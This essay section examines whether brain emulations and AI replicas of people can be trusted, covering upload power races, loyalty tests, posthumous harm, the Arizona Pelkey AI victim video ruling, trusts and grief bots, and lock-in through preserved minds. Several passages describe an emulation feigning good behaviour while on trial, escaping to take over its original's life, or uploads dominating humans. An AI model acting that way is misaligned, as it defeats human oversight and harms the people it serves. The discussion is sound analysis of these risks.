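Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that even an emulation that really is like its original should not have great power, because people are not aligned with one another. Locks and police exist because ordinary people cannot always be trusted with ordinary power. Stalin had human values but did not serve the people he ruled. Even loving parents keep some interests of their own, whereas an AI would need to have none to be safe with unlimited power.

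Laws work partly because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. Uploads could run faster, copy themselves, merge the copies and upgrade themselves. Dearnaley expects that if uploads raced to upgrade, the winner would dominate the other uploads and biological humans. He doesn't think a virtual palace would satisfy a dictator, since dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, and retiring is dangerous for someone with many enemies. He would ban most of these abilities or allow them only under conditions, such as giving up mental privacy, accepting changes that made the upload more aligned, or living under the supervision of a smarter AI. That AI would already have to be aligned, so he thinks developers must solve alignment before anyone uploads people.

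In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman worried that copies of one person might cooperate so closely that each would sacrifice itself for the group, making the group powerful and hard for outsiders to resist. He also thought such groups might make it easier to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation.

Dearnaley and Wyeth disagree less than they seem to. Wyeth does not believe in a single set of "human values" and wants to align each copy with one person. Such a copy could be perfectly loyal to that person and still be disastrous for everyone that person dislikes.

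Readers of Wyeth's post pressed him on three dangers:

- Some originals are cruel or fanatical. One reader described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no value on other people, and feared a faithful copy of a religious zealot even more. Wyeth would copy more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, and expects the decent ones to band together against the rest.
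- Owners of private servers could abuse emulations without anyone finding out. The reader who raised this doubted that governments would protect minds that could never rise up against them. Wyeth thinks nobody can predict such a society in detail, and hopes that early emulations would help to set good rules.
- Competitors could abandon human-like designs, for instance by building a mind that holds a million items in working memory instead of about seven. Wyeth suggests that regulators could ban reckless designs, that emulations might learn to improve themselves so well that staying aligned cost them almost nothing in performance, or that a few early ones could act before competitors caught up.

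The first answer works only if no upload gets far ahead of the others, which is what Dearnaley expects to happen. On the second, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that much depends on computer security, because if thieves can easily take over computers, they can take over the people running on them. The last answer leaves much of the problem to the emulations, so it assumes they are already trustworthy.

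### How much power an early emulation would have

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that each emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. An emulation could run at most about five times faster than a human. On the central estimate, an hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. One percent of the world's projected AI computing power in 2027 could run about 50 emulations.

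These figures make a sudden takeover by one early upload less likely, but they also weaken the case for relying on uploads. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that AI as capable as humans will arrive first and that human emulation will take at least about a year longer. By then AI would do most work better and more cheaply, so emulations would matter mainly if governments had stopped AI development. The paper gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that politics would then allow such a halt, or about a 1% chance of both.

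Wyeth also says that his plan probably requires a pause on more dangerous kinds of AI. He hopes that emulated researchers running 100 times faster could then work on alignment. That speed is far above the estimated limit for early machines.

A slightly inaccurate copy may be the more immediate danger. Small errors in the rules for how its neurons change could affect an emulation the way years of taking a drug affect a person. It would still be recognisably Ruth, but it might learn differently, control its emotions less well and have a different personality. Her past good conduct would then be poor evidence of how the copy would behave.

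### Whether the research itself does harm

Some critics think working towards emulation is dangerous even if a finished emulation would be safe. Researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole person. An AI developer could take a working model of a patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer, make it much larger and train it on other tasks. The result might learn as powerfully as a brain without having anyone's conscience. On this argument, the research does harm until it is nearly complete, and it is much more likely to stop partway than to be finished. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the model makes this worse, because it is easier to find something that works than to find out what a human brain does.

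Nick Bostrom warned of this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He added that even if emulation came first, people would still face a second transition, from emulations to AI.

One reply is that emulation research would barely speed up the arrival of advanced AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. But a project large enough to succeed might cost tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring advanced AI forward by about 100 days.

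Another reply is that wiring maps may reveal how the brain produces innate drives such as compassion, which could help with alignment, while adding little to what thousands of smaller studies have found about the cortex. Critics answer that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex. The objection is strongest against research into how neurons change over hours and days, because AI developers would most want to use those findings. But an emulation without such changes could behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, so making a lasting copy of a person requires the most dangerous part of the research.

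### Whether loyalty would last

For the original, the whole proposal depends on whether the emulation's loyalty would survive differences in speed, power and treatment.

Even at five times normal speed, an emulation would live through 50 years while its original lived through ten. One of Wyeth's readers, whose values had changed over the past ten years, expected a much faster copy to diverge quickly. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse how their values have changed, and that he feels protective towards his younger self. The reader answered that people naturally approve of their current values, which doesn't show that their younger selves would have agreed, and that someone could find the person they would become after centuries of change horrifying. Wyeth's reply gives Ruth some reason to think her emulation wouldn't kill her, but hardly any to think it would do what she asked.

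People stay loyal to their friends partly out of affection and partly because betrayal has bad consequences for the betrayer. An emulation much more powerful than its friends would escape those consequences, so only affection would keep it loyal. Nobody knows how much of the loyalty between people depends on each motive.

Mistreatment could make an upload dangerous. Wyeth concedes that an emulation forced to work constantly for nothing might try to escape and take over its original's life. Dearnaley's safeguards, which include reading an upload's thoughts and altering its character, might catch a dangerous upload, but they could also turn a loyal one against the people in charge. Bradley and Saad list both practices among the wrongs an AI company could do to an emulated mind.

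### Evidence that could come first

Researchers could test parts of this before anyone emulates a human. Byrnes describes an experiment in which a program learns the video game *Breakout* from scratch over a million rounds while another AI model learns to imitate it. The researchers then freeze the imitator and see whether it keeps improving as the first program would have. He predicts that it would not. If it did, imitation would look more promising as a way to copy people who learn. Researchers could also use simple agents that they fully understand to check whether an imitator works internally like the agent it copies.

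If a mouse emulation becomes possible, researchers could run it for months and compare its fearfulness, aggression and attachment to cage-mates with those of real mice. They could then introduce small errors into its learning rules to see how much error changes its temperament. This would test the comparison with drugs directly, but it would not test whether such errors affect how well a person keeps promises.

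Researchers could test replicas in simulations where helping the original required a sacrifice. They would vary how long the replica went without contact, how much money it controlled and how badly people treated it. They should repeat each test with replicas built from many people's files. If replicas of generous and ruthless people betrayed their originals equally often, the test would be measuring the underlying AI model. Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about emulations, since a replica can describe loyalty without feeling any.

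Records of human guardians and holders of powers of attorney could show how often people abuse control over someone who cannot easily stop them, and whether audits help. Most of these people still fear the law, so an emulation beyond the law's reach would probably behave worse than the records suggest.

None of this would show what a person would do with far more power than anyone has ever had. An operator could give a real emulation power gradually, but the emulation would understand that it was on trial and could behave well until it no longer had to. Each increase should therefore be small enough for other people to reverse, even if the emulation had behaved well only to get it.

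## Whether a copy can act for the dead

A powerful copy is safer if someone can take its power back, and the original person usually has the best claim to do that. Once she has died, she can no longer correct or dismiss the copy. People who believe that an emulation is the same person as its original will say that she has not died and can act for herself. If a copy claims to act for her, everyone else has to ask whether a dead person still has interests it could serve.

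### Whether the dead have interests

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist. His argument also implies that nothing that happens after our death can harm us. For example, if a company has a dead woman's replica praise a politician she despised, she no longer exists to be harmed by it.

Many philosophers reply that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) calls this the deprivationist defence. The defence does not help much with replicas, because a replica cannot take more life from someone who is already dead.

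Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to someone's interests and pointed out that people have interests in things they never experience. If a colleague ruins a woman's reputation, he harms her even if she never finds out. Feinberg saw no reason why such slander should stop being harmful once she had died.

The remaining problem is who suffers the harm, and when. George Pitcher answered in 1984 that the victim is the woman as she was when alive, not her corpse. On his account, the slander makes something true of her earlier life without causing anything in the past. Similarly, if the world ended during the next American presidency, it would already be true that the current president was the second to last. Feinberg accepted this account, which has the odd consequence that a woman who was perfectly content in 1990 was already worse off than she thought because of software a company wrote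 in 2026. *Welfare and Harm After Death* also defends posthumous harm, with an argument of the same form as Feinberg's and Parfit's from 1984, but presents its case as incomplete.

The philosopher Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that nobody can harm or wrong the dead. She thought people feel otherwise because they picture the dead as they were in life. We still have good reasons to carry out a will, such as what we owe the heirs and the value of the things the dead person wanted done.

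Feinberg and Callahan could agree on most rules for replicas. A replica that lies about a dead woman also deceives its listeners and hurts her family, and living people would worry if companies could do as they liked with their replicas after they died. The two disagree most clearly when the woman has no family, everyone knows the replica is a replica, and its owner makes it say shameful things for fun. Feinberg can still count the dead woman as the victim, but Callahan has to identify a living person who is harmed.

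Feinberg and Callahan would also disagree about whom a copy serves. On Feinberg's account, a copy can still act for the dead woman, who has interests that she can no longer revise. Callahan's account implies that only the living have interests a copy could serve.

### What a copy adds to a will

Suppose Ruth dies and leaves $200,000 to the music department of her son's old school. By the time the executor of her will is ready to pay, the school has merged with another and no longer teaches music. The will's text is fixed, so he can see that it doesn't cover this. He can read her letters, ask her friends or go to court. He could also ask her AI replica, which would tell him within seconds what she would have wanted and why.

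A copy can answer questions the dead person never considered. This is useful because a copy built from Ruth's letters might predict her wishes better than a judge who never knew her. But the copy will probably answer even if nothing in her file is relevant to the question, which hides the gap in her will. Ruth could have told the copy it had misunderstood her while she was alive, but now her son can only say that he thinks it has.

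Heirs could also keep rewording a question until the replica gave the answer they wanted. If each rewording had an independent 20% chance of producing the answer that suited Ruth's nephew, he would have an 89% chance of getting it at least once in ten attempts. An executor who consults a replica should therefore agree on the wording with all the heirs beforehand and keep a record of every question.

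### The Pelkey case

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a red light in Chandler, Arizona, during a road-rage confrontation. A court threw out the guilty verdicts from his first trial because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone, and a second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

American courts let victims' families speak before a judge passes sentence. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had kept notes for her statement for two years and collected 48 statements from other people who knew him. *After an Arizona man was shot* (Kim, 2025) reports that Wales then got stuck. She had not forgiven Horcasitas, but she could imagine her brother saying that he had. She wrote a script for Pelkey. Her husband and a business partner had a few days to turn it into a video, using several AI tools, a photo from his funeral and about four and a half minutes of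 old footage. They digitally trimmed his beard because it was causing technical problems.

AI supplied Pelkey's face and voice but not his words. The video could not answer questions, so it was not a full replica.

On 1 May 2025, after ten people had spoken in support of Pelkey, Wales played the video to Judge Todd Lang. The figure on screen first said that it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It thanked those who had come, told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." It also called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was.

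The defence did not object. "I loved that AI," Lang said. He called the forgiveness genuine and said he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Lang gave Horcasitas ten and a half, the most he could impose. Although the message expressed forgiveness, it may have made Pelkey more sympathetic and his death seem worse, or Lang might have imposed the same sentence without it.

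At the time, Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo told Kim that she saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because the audience was a judge and not a jury. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought sincere attempts to represent a dead victim were probably the least objectionable use of AI to create false videos.

Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike video had made invented statements seem authoritative. The state and the victims replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos that families show at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state added that Pelkey and his sister had been close, and that the script was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother had read in court.

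On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but cancelled his sentence. Because the defence had not objected at the time, he had to show a fundamental error, and the three judges agreed that he had. They held that the real footage of Pelkey was acceptable but that the AI depiction was unreliable, because it showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They could not tell exactly how it had affected the sentence, but they were sure it had played a role.

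The video disclosed that it was made with AI, but the judges found this inadequate. According to Brown (2026), a lawyer's summary of the ruling titled *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, the problem was that the video presented the sister's statements as coming directly from the victim. When a sister says "I think my brother would forgive you", listeners know the opinion is hers. The judges wrote that the video erased this "interpretive distance", and that "no disclaimer could cure that error".

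In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales said that she had meant to sway the judge and thought victims' families should have every opportunity to do so. She also said that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, although Bot Mutiny notes that the excerpt in the ruling refers to it several times. The same judge will conduct the new hearing, which had no date as of early October. Wales is ready to read the script aloud herself, which she said would change the delivery but not Chris's sentiment.

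Three weeks later, on 27 October, Wales joined a panel at Harvard. According to *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026), she said she had left out anything she was not absolutely sure her brother would say. She had not made him forgive Horcasitas, because she did not know whether he would have, or ask for any particular sentence. Yet Lang heard forgiveness, and he treated Pelkey's silence about the maximum sentence as meaningful, though Wales herself had wanted the maximum.

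So even a careful author could not control what her audience took from the video. People listen for a speaker's hints, tone and what he leaves unsaid, and here all of these came from Wales and the software. A model that generated a script from Pelkey's messages would not solve this problem. It might predict him better than his sister did, but a judge could still mistake the prediction for his testimony, and nobody could question the model under oath about the basis for it. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist on the Harvard panel, had a more basic objection to scripting other people, which was that "nobody is ever completely predictable."

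### Who has authority after a death

An agent's authority ends when the person who gave it dies. If a designer dies, her replica no longer has the authority to accept bookings for her, and someone should stop it promptly.

When a person dies, an executor takes control of her property or, if she left no will, a court appoints an administrator to do so. This person pays her debts and distributes what remains. If she wanted someone to manage money for longer, she could have put it in a trust, which a trustee runs for the people or purposes she named. Executors and trustees answer to the courts, which can remove them. A replica cannot be an executor or a trustee, because the law does not treat it as a person.

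Trusts let the dead control property for a long time, so English and American courts developed limits. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a gift had to become definite within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was made. This rule would let Ruth provide for her grandchildren but not decide who would own her house in 2300. England now allows most new trusts to last 125 years, and some American states, including South Dakota, have abolished the time limit. Charitable trusts can last forever, although courts can change their purposes if the original ones become impossible or impractical.

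These limits matter more if a trustee can consult a replica. A trust deed from 1926 doesn't cover most of the problems of 2026, so today's trustee has to use her own judgment. A deed that required her to follow the founder's replica would let the founder keep giving new instructions, and in South Dakota this could go on indefinitely.

Data law gives the dead much less control. The GDPR does not cover dead people's personal data, though it still protects living people mentioned in their emails. EU countries can make their own rules for the data of the dead. France lets people leave instructions about keeping, deleting or sharing their data after death, and name someone to carry them out. People can change these instructions at any time, and a company's terms of service cannot take away the right to leave them. If someone leaves no instructions, the heirs can get the data they need to settle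 the estate and can have accounts closed. A Frenchwoman could tell a company to delete her messages after her death, which would leave a replica's makers with much less material, but the French rules were not written with replicas in mind.

Several American states protect a dead person's likeness as a form of property:

| State | Whom it covers | How long it lasts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
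| New York | People whose identity had commercial value, and professional performers | 40 years after death | Commercial use of name, voice or likeness, and digital replicas of dead performers |
| California | People whose identity had commercial value | 70 years after death | Commercial use and, since AB 1836 took effect in January 2025, unauthorised replicas of voice or likeness in films, recordings and similar works |
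| Tennessee | Everyone | Ten years after death, and longer if the estate keeps using the right commercially | Commercial use of name, photograph, voice or likeness, including imitations of a voice |

In December 2025, New York strengthened its requirement that a dead person's estate consent to a replica. California exempts uses such as news, documentary and satire from its replica rule, and anyone who breaks the rule owes at least $10,000. Like the laws on living people's faces and voices, none of these laws gives an estate a right over how someone reasoned.

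Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School told the October panel that the law gives little consistent guidance on what survivors may do with a dead person's digital material. Someone who inherits a laptop full of family videos does not clearly have the right to use them to make a talking avatar.

### Why a licence is not a will

A right over someone's likeness determines who may use it and who gets paid. Suppose Ruth's nephew inherits the rights to her voice and licenses a replica of her to a drug company. The replica tells viewers that Ruth would have trusted the company's new medicine. The nephew can authorise the company to broadcast this, but his permission does not make it Ruth's opinion. He also has a financial reason to approve whatever sells.

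A will takes effect because a living person with the necessary mental capacity decided on its contents and approved it, usually by signing in front of witnesses. A statement that Ruth's replica makes after her death meets none of these conditions. The objection that an accurate prediction is not a choice is even stronger after death, because Ruth will never recover and confirm the prediction.

Ruth could use her own authority while she was alive, though. Founders of trusts often write a letter of wishes, which guides the trustee without binding her. Ruth's letter could ask the trustee to consult a particular version of Ruth's replica on named subjects for ten years. The trustee would report the replica's answers as predictions, compare them with what Ruth wrote, and make the decision herself. This keeps the interpretive distance that the Arizona judges wanted and leaves the heirs a living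 person they can sue.

People can also forbid replicas, with mixed success. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights to his likeness to a charity and restricted their use for 25 years. In October 2025 his daughter Zelda was still asking strangers to stop sending her AI videos of him. The legal scholar Victoria Haneman has proposed letting estates delete a dead person's data for a limited time, which would prevent some replicas.

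### Replicas used in mourning

Many people who want a replica of a dead relative want to talk to it, not to have it make decisions. O'Grady mentions two services, Seance AI and Re;memory, which charge for chatbots or avatars based on someone's photos, videos, posts and emails. Other people use language models to prepare "death bots" of themselves for their families.

Copies of the dead can appeal to people who are grieving. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026) includes an interview with Jack Manning, a doctoral candidate at the University of Colorado Boulder who lost his sister more than ten years ago. His family spent hundreds of hours raising money for a volunteer project in her memory, and he now studies how language models might help people with memorials. Wales found that making the video of her brother helped her grieve, and she could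 finally look at photos of him again. The video also let her teenage son hear his uncle say goodbye, but the family could have had these benefits without showing it to a judge.

In a 2024 paper, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge imagined three ways such services could go wrong:

- A woman talks to a replica of her grandmother. When her free trial of the premium version ends, the replica starts recommending a food-delivery company in her grandmother's voice.
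- A dying mother leaves a replica to help her eight-year-old son grieve, and it begins to suggest that he will see her again.
- An elderly man secretly pays for a 20-year subscription. After his death, his adult children receive messages from his replica. One of them wants it to stop but cannot cancel, because the contract was their father's.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies get consent from both the person copied and the people who will talk to the replica. They also recommend that companies restrict the services to adults, make clear to users that they are talking to software, and offer a dignified way to retire a replica, such as a digital funeral.

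The third story is the hardest. If Feinberg is right, the father may have an interest in being remembered as he planned. But his children have to live with the messages. Each child should be able to stop receiving them without deleting the replica for a sibling who finds it comforting. A company can easily offer this, and doing so overrides the father's wishes only where they intrude on someone else's life.

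Evidence about actual users is limited. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots. They generally found the chatbots helpful, and some valued being able to talk about their grief without burdening their friends. But people who had a bad experience may have been less willing to take part, and ten interviews cannot show whether replicas help or delay recovery. To find out, researchers would have to follow a much larger group of users for a year or more and compare them with similar mourners who had not used a replica.

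There is better evidence about how much people think the dead person's wishes should matter. In a study published in 2024, the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki asked Americans about a company offering to recreate a young woman who had died. Of the respondents, 58% found this acceptable if she had consented, but only 3% did if she had refused. Most did not want to be recreated themselves. Silence should therefore probably count as a refusal, at least for replicas that outsiders can use. That rule would be hard on families like Pelkey's, because few people who die suddenly at 37 have left instructions about AI.

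### Preserved minds and lasting control

While a dead father's replica can trouble a family for 20 years, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether preserved minds could help control a civilisation for millions or even trillions of years. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It assesses what would then be feasible, not what is likely.

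Founders have always struggled to control institutions after their deaths. They can write down their aims, but a short text does not settle every case, and the people who inherit an institution have aims of their own. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove both obstacles. If the founders were emulated, their successors could wake the emulations and ask them about each new question. Without emulation, the successors could consult preserved AI minds designed to give mostly unambiguous judgments. AI workers that shared the founders' goals could then carry out the decisions.

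The information itself could last because computers can correct copying errors. Suppose three machines each store a copy of a mind, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting a given bit before the next check. If the machines always restore the version that at least two of them agree on, the chance of keeping a wrong bit is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million. More copies and more frequent checks make the chance smaller still, and storing copies in different places protects them from local disasters.

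A mind that keeps learning could change its values, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests resetting it. For each important decision, an institution would start a fresh copy with its founder's original values and tell it only what it needed to know. Whoever wrote this briefing could influence the answer, so the institution might brief several copies differently, let some of them advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the question. Majority votes among many slightly different minds could remove random drift.

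Voting helps only if the minds make different mistakes. A thousand copies of a founder who thought women should not vote would all agree, and the institution would record no error. Resetting has the same weakness. Ruth changed her mind about animal experiments because a drug saved her son, but a copy that the institution reset before every decision would never live through anything comparable, so it would keep the views the founder held on the day of the scan. If the copy were conscious and a new person, the institution would also wake someone for each ruling and then end her life.

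*AGI and Lock-in* recognises that the founders' values might not survive open inquiry. It notes that a sufficiently conservative institution could keep its AI systems away from any situation or argument that might change them. In the extreme, the institution could halt progress in philosophy, or in technology and society generally.

The other requirement is power. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if most major economic and military powers jointly founded such an institution and let it defend itself, it could probably prevent anyone from overthrowing it. It could run more loyal AI systems than it had opponents, watch for rival weapons, and keep copies of everything it needed on several planets. All this depends on first learning how to align AI reliably, which the paper says people could probably do with enough time and effort.

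Lasting stability could also be good. *AGI and Lock-in* gives examples such as a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction, a guarantee that future decisions will be democratic, and always doing what some particular group of humans would have wanted. A guarantee of democracy lets each generation choose its own policies. But if an institution always follows its founders, every later generation has to live under substituted judgment, and no founder is left to say when the copies are wrong.

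Even if Feinberg is right that the dead have interests, those of a few founders seem unlikely to outweigh those of everyone born after them. Courts already apply this reasoning on a small scale when they limit trusts or change a charity's purpose. But courts can do this only because trustees have to obey them, and an institution with uncontested power would not have to. Any end date or right of the living to overrule the preserved minds would have to be in place before the institution gained that power.
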